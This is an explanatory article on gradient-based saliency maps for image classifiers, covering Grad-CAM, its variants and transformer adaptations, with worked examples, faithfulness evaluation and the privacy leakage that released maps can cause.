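# Explaining image classifier decisions with gradient-based saliency maps, and the privacy questions they raise

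## What is a saliency map, and what would make it faithful?

A saliency map is an image-shaped array of scores that records how much each pixel or region of a picture mattered to an image classifier's prediction. Software usually displays it as a heatmap, a coloured overlay in which the warmest colours mark the highest scores. Developers consult such maps when they look for faults in a classifier, and a hospital might show one to a radiologist beside the prediction, so that she can see which part of the scan lay behind it. (The term has an older use in the study of vision, for maps of where people's eyes settle first.)

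A saliency map is useful only if it describes the network correctly, which is hard to check. Privacy becomes a concern once people other than the developer can see the map. Because it is computed from the network and the picture, it may contain information about both, and about the images used to train the network.

### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (its red, green and blue brightness). A convolutional network processes this grid in layers. Each convolutional layer contains a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, often 3 by 3. The layer places a filter over one patch of its input, multiplies each number in the patch by the weight that covers it, adds up the products, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. This last step is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. In symbols, the result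 at one position is max(0, Σ θ·f), where θ represents the filter's weights and f the numbers under the filter.

Repeating the operation at every position yields a new grid of numbers, called activations. This grid is the filter's feature map for that image, and its values are high wherever the image contains the pattern that the filter's weights match. The next layer takes all the feature maps as input, so its filters respond to combinations of patterns. Training sets the weights, so nobody chooses the patterns by hand, which is why a trained network needs explaining.

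In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built small networks of this kind to sort 32 by 32 pixel photographs into ten classes. The first layer in one of them has 96 filters and so produces 96 feature maps. Pooling steps shrink the grid by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, and the final grid measures 6 by 6. The last convolutional layer has ten feature maps, one per class, and the network averages each map over its 36 positions to get that class's score.

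A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Saliency methods mostly use the score S of a class rather than its probability, because a fall in the other scores is enough to raise the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this reason for maximising the score when they generated artificial images of a class, and they also used the score for their saliency maps.

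The gradient is how fast the class score changes when one number in the network changes slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the gradient for that pixel is 3. Backpropagation computes the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass, starting at the score and multiplying rates of change layer by layer. Training uses the same algorithm to adjust the weights, but a saliency map method keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradients at the pixels. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) stops the backward pass early and uses the gradients at the feature maps instead.

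### The simplest map, on three pixels

Simonyan and colleagues proposed mapping the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel. For a colour image, they took the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. They motivated this with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels. A three-pixel model is enough to show why the idea is natural and where it misleads. Let the score be 5x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

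| Pixel | Value | Gradient (= weight) | Absolute gradient | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −1 | 1 | −0.4 |

The score is 1.9. The absolute gradient ranks pixel 1 highest because brightening it by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the score, more than the same change to any other pixel would. But pixel 1 is already almost black, so making it fully black would lower the score only to 1.4, whereas blackening pixel 2 would lower it to 0.1. The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much a small change to a pixel would alter the score. To measure contribution, which is how much of the current score a pixel supplies, we multiply its weight by its value. Taking the absolute value of the gradient also hides that pixel 3 counts against the class.

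*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same point with two investments. One returns 1.05 times the stake and the other returns ten times, so an investor with an extra dollar should put it in the second. But if the investor has already put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000.

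A pixel's contribution depends on what its value is compared with. The last column of the table compares each pixel with black. We could instead compare it with its average over many images, and for a linear model the contribution would then be the weight times the difference between the value and the average. If all three pixels average 0.5, the contributions are −2.0, 0.8 and 0.1. Pixel 1 now has the largest effect, and it counts against the class because it is darker than usual. Both sets of numbers are valid, but they measure contribution relative to different reference points, and heatmaps seldom state which one was used.

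Real networks are not linear, but Simonyan and colleagues justify using the gradient on the grounds that, close to a given image, the score behaves approximately like a weighted sum, with the gradients as weights. This approximation may not hold farther from the image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a tiny network with one input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the entire output. A gradient map can therefore miss an important feature because small changes to that feature no longer affect the output, an effect known as saturation.

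Gradients are also unstable. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved in small steps between two versions of a photograph that a person could not tell apart. The network classified every version correctly, yet the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated sharply. These fluctuations may be why raw gradient maps look like scattered dots.

### The other methods in common use

Most later methods try to repair one of these defects. Several of them dispense with gradients altogether.

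- Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change beyond 50 copies.
- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image (often black) to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two pixel values. The scores add up to the difference in output between the two images.
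- Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg and colleagues, runs the backward pass but discards negative values at every ReLU. The pictures are sharp, but the result is no longer a true gradient.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the class score and passes it back layer by layer, splitting each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they fed it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same at each layer.
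- Occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, as Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*.
- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, greys out random sets of image patches and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's answers, giving most weight to versions close to the original. A patch's score is its coefficient in that model.
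- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, scores a feature by the average change in the expected output when its value becomes known, taken over all the orders in which one could reveal the features. In practice software estimates this average.

Many of these methods agree on a linear model with a black baseline. Ancona and colleagues proved this for gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, a standard form of layer-wise relevance propagation, and occlusion of one pixel at a time. They also proved that gradient times input and that form of relevance propagation are equivalent in any network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, so agreement between those two maps doesn't independently confirm either one.

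Outside the linear case, the methods can give different scores even for trivial functions. Take an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, since it alone limits the result. SHAP averages over the orders in which the inputs can be added and gives each input half, since the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues, who set out this example, concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Ancona and colleagues showed that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the methods they analysed can assign scores that, for every possible group of pixels, sum to the effect of removing that group; one number per pixel cannot represent the joint effects of several pixels.

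### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Earlier work on explanations had often conflated the two. A faithful saliency map marks the regions the network used and no others.

A network trained on photographs in which nearly every dog stands on a lawn might learn to detect the green texture and give a high "dog" score to any picture with enough grass. If the heatmap for one of these photographs covers the dog, it is plausible, because a person would look there, but unfaithful, because the network relied on the grass. A faithful map would cover the lawn, even though that would look like a mistake. The unfaithful map is harmful because it reassures the viewer about a network that will fail on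 a dog at the beach. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

When a network classifies an ordinary photograph of a dog on grass, nobody knows whether it used the dog or the grass. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, addressed this by pasting objects such as dogs into scenes such as bamboo forests and training two networks on the composites, one to name the object and one to name the scene. Test accuracy confirmed that the networks relied on different parts of the image. The object network scored 93.1% on objects with the scene removed and 9.7% on scenes with the object removed, while the scene network scored 95.5% on scenes alone and 9.8% on objects alone. If a saliency method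 highlights the dog equally strongly for both networks on the same picture, it must be wrong about at least one of them, however sensible the heatmap looks.

Looking at a map therefore cannot establish its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They would also exclude human-provided labels from the evaluation, because labels encode what the model ought to do. This objection undermines some common evidence for saliency maps. Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad by whether the highlights fell coherently on the object, and found that it did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients across 200 images. This is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. They acknowledged that the scattered dots in a raw gradient map might accurately show what the network does, in which case smoothing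 would make the map look better but represent the network less accurately.

The same goes for scoring a map by how much of it lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues point to a photograph of a butterfly on a leaf, where their method also highlighted the leaf. The leaf may well have helped the network, but this score would treat highlighting it as an error.

Better performance by users doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text model by highlighting random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights don't show which words the model used.

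Faithfulness therefore has to be tested indirectly. One can alter the network and check that the map changes, or remove the highlighted regions and check that the prediction changes. Every such test rests on an assumption. Removal, for example, is easiest to interpret if each region contributes independently of the rest, which isn't true even of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any method to fail on some input, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and kinds of input, rather than whether it is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes faithfulness as still an open validation problem, with different tests able to reach different conclusions.

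### What a released map may give away

The three-pixel model also shows why a saliency map can be sensitive information. Its signed gradients are 5, 2 and −1, which are the model's weights, so a single gradient map reveals the whole model except for a constant. Its contributions are 0.5, 1.8 and −0.4, and anyone who knows the weights can divide the contributions by them to recover the pixel values 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4. Maps of deep networks expose the same kind of information about the model and its input, though it is harder to recover.

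A saliency map may help an attacker decide whether a particular picture was among the training images (membership inference). It may also help someone who obtains the map to reconstruct the image it explains (model inversion), and this can happen to a patient whose scan was never used in training. Finally, it may make the model easier to copy (model extraction), which harms the owner more directly than it harms anyone in the data.

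Predictions leak information too, even without a map. The relevant quantity is therefore what the map adds, the marginal leakage. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, define it as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M measures the success of attack A, o is the prediction, e the explanation, K what the attacker already knows, and Q the number of queries the attacker may make. If an attack identified 60% of the training images using predictions alone and 63% using predictions and heatmaps, at the same false positive rate, the marginal leakage would be three percentage points. If M measures error instead, as it may for reconstructed images, the sign is reversed.

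Many studies do not meet the condition that K, Q and the attack itself stay the same. A new attack often brings a better optimiser or a cleverer way of choosing queries along with the explanations, and all of the improvement in the headline figure is then credited to the map. Oksuz and colleagues describe one membership attack that used saliency maps to decide which parts of an image to disturb, but a version without explanations also beat the older attacks by a wide margin. The baseline matters as well, because a service that returns only a class name gives an attacker less to start from than one that returns every probability, so the same heatmap could add more in the first case.

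## How does Grad-CAM turn gradients into a heatmap?

Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). The older method needs no gradients but works only on networks with a particular final stage.

### Class activation mapping

The network must end in global average pooling, which replaces each feature map of the last convolutional layer with its average. The class score is then a weighted sum of these averages. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the activation of feature map k at position (i, j), Z the number of positions in the grid, and wₖ the weight that connects map k to the class. Leaving out a constant term, the score is

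S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

The order of addition makes no difference, so we can sum over the feature maps first and over the positions second:

S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) ]

The expression in square brackets gives one number per grid position, and these numbers form the class activation map. Their average is the class score, so the map divides the score exactly among the positions.

Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, points out that each of these numbers, once the constant term is added back, is the score the final layer would give if it received that position alone. He used this to look for evidence hidden by the averaging. One of his test sets was ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Five networks ranked the right class first for only 3.8% to 23.3% of these photographs, but the right class had the highest score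 in at least one position for 30.6% to 56.9%. The second test is easier because the class can rank first at any of many positions. Still, the result suggests that a small object can score highly at its own position but be outranked after averaging.

The division is exact for the grid but not for the pixels, because every convolutional layer combines neighbouring values and an activation near the end of the network therefore depends on a wide area of the image. A high number at one position doesn't prove that the pixels directly beneath it were responsible.

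The main drawback of CAM is the architecture it requires. VGG-16, a widely used network with 16 layers of weights, passes its last feature maps through several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, so no single weight links a feature map to a class. Zhou and colleagues had to remove these layers from VGG-16 and two other networks, add a new convolutional layer and average pooling, and continue training on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, the standard collection for testing classifiers. Accuracy usually fell by one or two percentage points. The resulting map also explains the altered network, not the original.

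### The algorithm, step by step

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed this restriction by using gradients to estimate the missing weights. The method needs no retraining and works on any convolutional network whose score is a differentiable function of its feature maps.

1. Run the image through the network. Keep the feature maps of the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one, and the score S of the class to be explained.
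2. Backpropagate from that score alone, and stop at the chosen layer. This gives a gradient ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) for every activation.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map to get one weight per map.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results, position by position.
5. Replace negative totals with zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, and display them as colours.

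In symbols, step 3 is

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

and steps 4 and 5 together are

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

A small example shows what each step does. Suppose that the last layer has two feature maps on a 2 by 2 grid. The first responds to a dog's face in the top left corner of the picture, and the second to a cat's ear in the bottom right:

A₁ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 0], [0, 2]]

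Suppose also that the gradient of the "dog" score is 1 at every position of the first map and −0.5 at every position of the second. The averages are then α₁ = 1 and α₂ = −0.5, and the weighted sum is

1 · [[4, 0], [0, 0]] − 0.5 · [[0, 0], [0, 2]] = [[4, 0], [0, −1]]

Replacing the negative value with zero leaves [[4, 0], [0, 0]]. The heatmap highlights the top left quarter of the picture, where the dog is.

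To explain "cat" instead, we start the backward pass from the cat score. The feature maps stay the same, but the weights change, say to −0.5 and 1. The sum is then [[−2, 0], [0, 2]], and the final map is [[0, 0], [0, 2]], which highlights the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues call such maps class-discriminative. Raw gradient maps and guided backpropagation largely lack this property. In the researchers' photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture for both classes.

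The final heatmap leaves out two pieces of information. The cat's ear lowered the dog score, but after step 5 its corner looks the same as the two empty corners. Rescaling also turns the dog map's peak of 4 and the cat map's peak of 2 into 1, so the two heatmaps look equally intense. A viewer therefore can't tell from the colours which class had more evidence, or whether the evidence was stronger in one photograph than in another.

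### When Grad-CAM reduces to class activation mapping

In a network that ends in average pooling and one weighted sum, each activation contributes to the score with weight wₖ/Z. The gradient is therefore wₖ/Z at every position of map k, and averaging it changes nothing:

αₖ = wₖ/Z

Before Grad-CAM drops the negative values, its map is the class activation map divided by Z, and the rescaling in step 6 removes this constant. The example above fits such a network with four positions and final weights of 4 and −2, which give gradients of 1 and −0.5. The feature maps average 1 and 0.5, so the score is 4 · 1 − 2 · 0.5 = 3, which is also the sum of the four numbers in [[4, 0], [0, −1]].

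In VGG-16 and other networks with more layers after the feature maps, the gradient usually varies from position to position, and Grad-CAM replaces these values with their average. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight as a partial linearisation of the rest of the network. The weighted sum may then not add up to the score, and averaging can highlight the wrong places. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) explains that a later method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead.

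Grad-CAM is thus closer to the "weight × value" column of the three-pixel table than to the plain gradient, because it multiplies an estimate of sensitivity by the actual activation. Its implicit reference point is a feature map of all zeros, which means that the filter found its pattern nowhere. Like the plain gradient, Grad-CAM is unreliable under saturation, because a pattern's weight can be near zero even when the pattern contributed a lot to the score.

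### The choice of layer and the coarse grid

Filters in early layers respond to edges and textures that many classes share, while those in later layers respond to larger patterns such as parts of objects. The fully connected layers that follow discard the spatial grid. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore expected the last convolutional layer to offer the best compromise between meaning and position. When they applied Grad-CAM to progressively earlier layers of VGG-16, the highlighted region matched the cat in the photograph less and less well. They judged the match by eye, so the comparison shows which layer gives the most plausible map, not which gives the map most faithful to the model.

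Grad-CAM's map is coarse because it uses a late layer. In VGG-16 the last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, so for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, Grad-CAM computes 196 numbers and stretches them over 50,176 pixels. Each number covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The smooth outlines in a published heatmap come from interpolation and don't show where the network located a boundary. Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that the coarse grid was why their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles. Zhou and colleagues had earlier attributed the poor results of GoogLeNet, another standard network, at locating objects to its 7 by 7 grid. Their altered version with a 14 by 14 grid located objects better but classified slightly worse.

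Guided Grad-CAM is meant to recover the detail by enlarging the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. For the class "tiger cat", the product shows stripes, ears and eyes on the cat, and almost nothing on the dog beside it. The coarse Grad-CAM map selects the region, but the fine lines inside it come from guided backpropagation, which produces much the same lines whichever class it explains. The stripes are therefore weaker evidence about the "tiger cat" score than their sharpness suggests.

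### The localisation results, and why they don't prove faithfulness

The early evidence for both methods came largely from the ImageNet localisation challenge, in which a system must name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Neither network was trained on boxes. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of each Grad-CAM map above 15% of its maximum and boxed the largest connected region. Zhou and colleagues did the same with a 20% threshold. The table gives the results on the validation images. "Top-1" means that only the network's first choice of class counts.

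| Method | Network | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16, unchanged | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| Class activation mapping | VGG-16, altered and retrained | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Plain gradients | VGG-16, unchanged | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |

Top-1 error overstates Grad-CAM's lead over class activation mapping, because a wrong class counts as a localisation error even if the box is perfect. To correct for this, we can divide the share of images with both the right class and a good box by the share with the right class. Grad-CAM then drew a good box for 62.5% of the images that its network classified correctly, class activation mapping for 64.3%, and plain gradients for 55.8%. So Grad-CAM's boxes were no better than class activation mapping's in 2016, and its advantage was that it left the classifier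 intact. The figure for plain gradients depends on GrabCut, a separate segmentation program that turned the scattered dots into regions, so it doesn't measure the gradient map alone.

These numbers are now of historical interest, and like any score based on hand-drawn boxes, they don't measure faithfulness. In one photograph of two people, the Grad-CAM map covered the faces but not the clothes. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that the faces most distinguished the class. If so, the map was faithful, but it would still get a lower score when compared with the full outline of a person.

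Selvaraju and colleagues also tested individual design choices. Removing a ReLU from the method raised the top-1 localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%. (The baseline error was higher in these tests because they used one crop per image instead of ten.) But taking the absolute value of every gradient lowered the error to 58.19%. The sign of a gradient shows whether a pattern supports the class or counts against it, so this change improves the score even though it discards information about the network. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so the test hardly penalises a map that confuses classes, and they kept the signed version.

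*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 methods of this family, treats localisation and faithfulness as separate criteria for this reason. It also notes that many of the methods are used to produce rough object outlines for training other networks. A map that covers the whole object is better for that purpose, even if the classifier used only part of it.

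### Grad-CAM++

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) tried to fix two faults they saw in Grad-CAM heatmaps. The heatmaps often missed some of the dogs in a photograph of several, and often covered only part of an animal that appeared alone.

They use an invented example to trace both faults to the averaging step. Three feature maps of 80 positions each detect different parts of the object, in patterns that cover 15, 4 and 2 positions. Activation and gradient are both 1 where the pattern is present and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest pattern appears at about 13% of the brightness of the largest, although each activation affects the score equally.

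Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ aₖ(i, j) · max(0, ∂Y/∂Aₖ(i, j))

Here Y is the exponential of the class score. Taking the exponential multiplies all the gradients by the same factor, so the relative weights don't change. The coefficients aₖ(i, j) are new. In the example, Chattopadhyay and colleagues choose them so that all three maps get a weight of 1 and appear equally bright. For real networks, they derive a general formula from second and third derivatives.

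Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, show that this formula, in the form that most software uses, simplifies to

aₖ(i, j) = 1 / (2 + g · T)

where g is the gradient of the class score at that position and T the sum of all activations in the feature map. If g · T is small compared with 2, every coefficient is close to one half. The weight is then half the sum of the positive gradients, which is Grad-CAM without the negative ones. In a VGG-16 network, Lerma and Lucas found that the coefficients for a sample photograph mostly lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and they saw the same pattern across 10,000 photographs.

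In the invented example, with gradients of 1, the formula gives weights in the ratio 0.88 to 0.67 to 0.50, which is much more even than Grad-CAM's. With gradients of 0.001, the ratio is about 7.5 to 2 to 1, the same as Grad-CAM's, so the formula no longer corrects for small patterns.

Lerma and Lucas also object to the derivation. It uses a single equation per class to determine all the coefficients, but that equation has infinitely many solutions. It also treats the coefficients as constants while differentiating, although they depend on the activations. The formula is unstable too, because the denominator can come close to zero. Across the 10,000 photographs, one coefficient reached about −1.4 million. Lerma and Lucas accept that Grad-CAM++ usually scores better than Grad-CAM in published comparisons, but they attribute most of the gain to dropping the negative gradients. Chattopadhyay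 and colleagues' own results support this, because performance fell markedly when they put the negative gradients back.

Some software drops the negative gradients and still calls the result Grad-CAM. Other programs take the gradient of the class probability instead of the class score. Two heatmaps labeled Grad-CAM may therefore come from different formulas.

Most other methods based on Grad-CAM keep the weighted sum but change how they calculate the weights, as Eshghi and colleagues describe. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and uses the resulting score as the weight. Ablation-CAM bases each weight on how the score changes when it removes that feature map. Both avoid gradients but need many more passes through the network. LayerCAM weights each position in a feature map by its own positive gradient, which makes the finer grids of earlier layers usable. Finer-CAM explains the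 difference between the scores of a class and a similar class, rather than the score of one class.

### Vision transformers

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. Its layers mix information between tokens through self-attention, in which each token takes a weighted average of the others. Many versions add a class token, which corresponds to no patch and collects information for the final prediction.

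To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, a programmer sets aside the class token and arranges the patch tokens in their original positions. A 224 by 224 pixel picture with 16 by 16 patches gives 196 tokens, which fill a 14 by 14 grid, the same size as in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. The first number of every token forms the first feature map, the second number forms the second, and so on, and the two formulas apply as before. Karjauv notes that class activation mapping also works in transformers that average their patch tokens before the final layer.

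When a transformer classifies from the class token, the patch tokens have no influence on the prediction after the final mixing step, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. Programmers have to use an earlier point in the network or take the gradients from the class token. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applies Grad-CAM at the normalisation step after the last transformer block. Whether the patch gradients at that step are useful depends on how the classifier uses the tokens.

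In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a standard transformer can produce well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for one photograph and one class. Each of its many blocks contains six candidate places from which to take the "feature maps", and there are at least two ways to compute the weights. For a picture of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, some its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the dog. The researchers also examined 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a close relative on transformers. Only 26 justified the adaptation or said whose adaptation they followed, and 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. A researcher could therefore pick the best-looking map from a large set, even unintentionally, without readers being able to tell.

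Self-attention also weakens the link between a position on the grid and the pixels beneath it. Karjauv tested this on ImageNet photographs with marked objects. In two networks with self-attention, at least one background position voted for the object's class in 89.2% and 90.3% of the photographs. Covering the object reduced these shares to 35.8% and 37.9%, so most of the background votes depended on the object being visible. In three convolutional networks, the shares were 34.5% to 55.3% before covering and 24.6% to 34.7% after. A highlighted patch of sky in a transformer's heatmap may therefore carry information about a bird elsewhere in the picture, and it is hard to tell from the map whether the network used the sky itself.

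Grad-CAM suits some transformers better than others. The Swin transformer computes attention within small windows and keeps its tokens in a grid that shrinks from stage to stage, like the feature maps of a convolutional network. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) argue that this makes Swin suitable for Grad-CAM, and that the layout of the final features matters more than whether the network uses attention. They tested heatmaps for defects on semiconductor wafers by deleting the highest-ranked regions first and measuring how quickly the prediction weakened, where lower scores are better. Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on Swin and two convolutional networks, while attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, scored 0.211 on a plain vision transformer. RISE, which covers random parts of the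 image and records the prediction, scored about 0.1 on every network, so the gap seems to come from the explanation methods rather than the networks. But the ranking of the network families reversed when they blurred the deleted regions instead of blacking them out, so the result holds only for blacked-out regions.

Several newer methods take gradients with respect to the attention weights rather than the tokens. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) computes how the score would change with each attention weight, discards the negative values, and averages the rest over all layers. On photographs with labelled points, its maps overlapped the named objects far better than Grad-CAM's (48.4% against 8.7% for the smallest model tested), even though the researchers had searched for the layer where Grad-CAM did best. This is again a localisation result, but LeGrad also beat Grad-CAM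 when the researchers removed the highlighted regions.

### Models that combine images and text

Some models have no fixed list of classes. CLIP, a widely used example, converts an image and a caption each into a list of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are. Grad-CAM can use this similarity in place of the class score, so the heatmap can show which parts of a picture match a caption such as "a dog is playing with frisbee".

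Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, found that ordinary Grad-CAM works poorly here. They had to take the tokens from the second-to-last layer, since those in the last layer have no gradient, and the maps highlighted unrelated spots. Their own method uses the last attention layer, where the class token gathers information from the patches. The value for patch i is

Hᵢ = max(0, Σ꜀ w꜀ λᵢ vᵢ꜀)

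where vᵢ꜀ is the c-th number that patch i passes to the class token, w꜀ the gradient of the similarity with respect to the c-th number the class token receives, and λᵢ how well the patch matches what the class token is looking for. The structure is that of Grad-CAM, with an extra factor for position. The weights need no averaging over positions, because they come from a single token. For λᵢ, Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's own attention weights with a gentler scaling, because the real ones were close to zero for almost every patch. This gives a fuller picture, but it also departs from what the model computed. In one photograph of a person in the snow, the word "holding" highlighted the hands and "standing" the legs, along with some upright sticks in the background.

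Models that answer in sentences add another problem because each word they produce depends on the earlier ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, start from class activation mapping. For each generated word, they multiply the features of every image patch by the output layer's weights for that word. They noticed that the map for "fork" also lit up the plate, because the model had already written "plate". Their method estimates this interference from the maps of related earlier words and subtracts it.

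The resulting maps are cleaner and overlap better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. But a model might well generate "fork" partly because the image contains a plate, and the subtraction would then remove something the model used. The evaluation can't show whether this happens, because Li and colleagues chose to measure plausibility. They argue that tests which remove parts of the image are invalid for such models, because the altered image leads to a different sentence. *GLIMPSE* (2025) instead combines the word-level results into one map for the whole answer. It multiplies attention weights by their positive gradients, which requires a separate backward pass for every generated token.

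## When does Grad-CAM highlight regions the network did not use?

Grad-CAM's averaging step loses no information when average pooling follows the feature maps. In other networks, a pattern can raise the class score in one part of the image and lower it in another, and one averaged weight per feature map cannot represent both effects.

### What averaging discards

Suppose that a network has one feature map on a 2 by 2 grid, followed by a fully connected layer with a separate weight for each position. The activations and gradients are

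A = [[4, 0], [0, 4]] and ∂S/∂A = [[2, 0], [0, −1]]

The filter's pattern appears in the top left and lower right corners. The first contributes 2 · 4 = 8 to the score and the second contributes −1 · 4 = −4, so the score is 4. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients to get 0.25 and multiplies the whole feature map by it to get [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. Both corners look equally important, but removing the pattern from the lower right corner would raise the score to 8.

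The average also includes the gradients at the two empty positions, although those positions contribute nothing to the score. If these gradients were −2 instead of 0, the score would still be 4, but the average would fall to −0.75. The weighted map would then be [[−3, 0], [0, −3]], and Grad-CAM would replace the negative values with zero, leaving the heatmap blank. *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) describes blank maps that arise this way.

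Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed multiplying each activation by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

In both versions of the example, HiResCAM gives [[8, 0], [0, −4]]. These values add up to the score, and removing the negative value leaves only the top left corner highlighted.

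Draelos and Carin prove that this holds whenever the last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer, because the products are then the terms that the network adds up, apart from a constant. If average pooling comes first, as in a standard ResNet, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map. Consistent with this, Zhang and Günther (2026) report in *FAME* that both methods have a 38.76% overlap with hand-drawn boxes on ImageNet. Neither method has a guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, where gradient times activation only approximates a contribution.

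To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin removed the average pooling from two standard networks and retrained them on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 classes of object. They report that Grad-CAM's average distance from the locations the network used ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and network, while HiResCAM's was zero. The zero follows from their proof rather than the experiment, so the figures only measure how far the two methods' maps differ.

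Their survey of crowd workers is more informative. Workers compared 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps without knowing which method had produced each one. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the named object. Grad-CAM's maps thus usually looked more plausible, even though they were less faithful to the network. For sofas, 80% of the answers on focus favoured Grad-CAM and 13% favoured HiResCAM.

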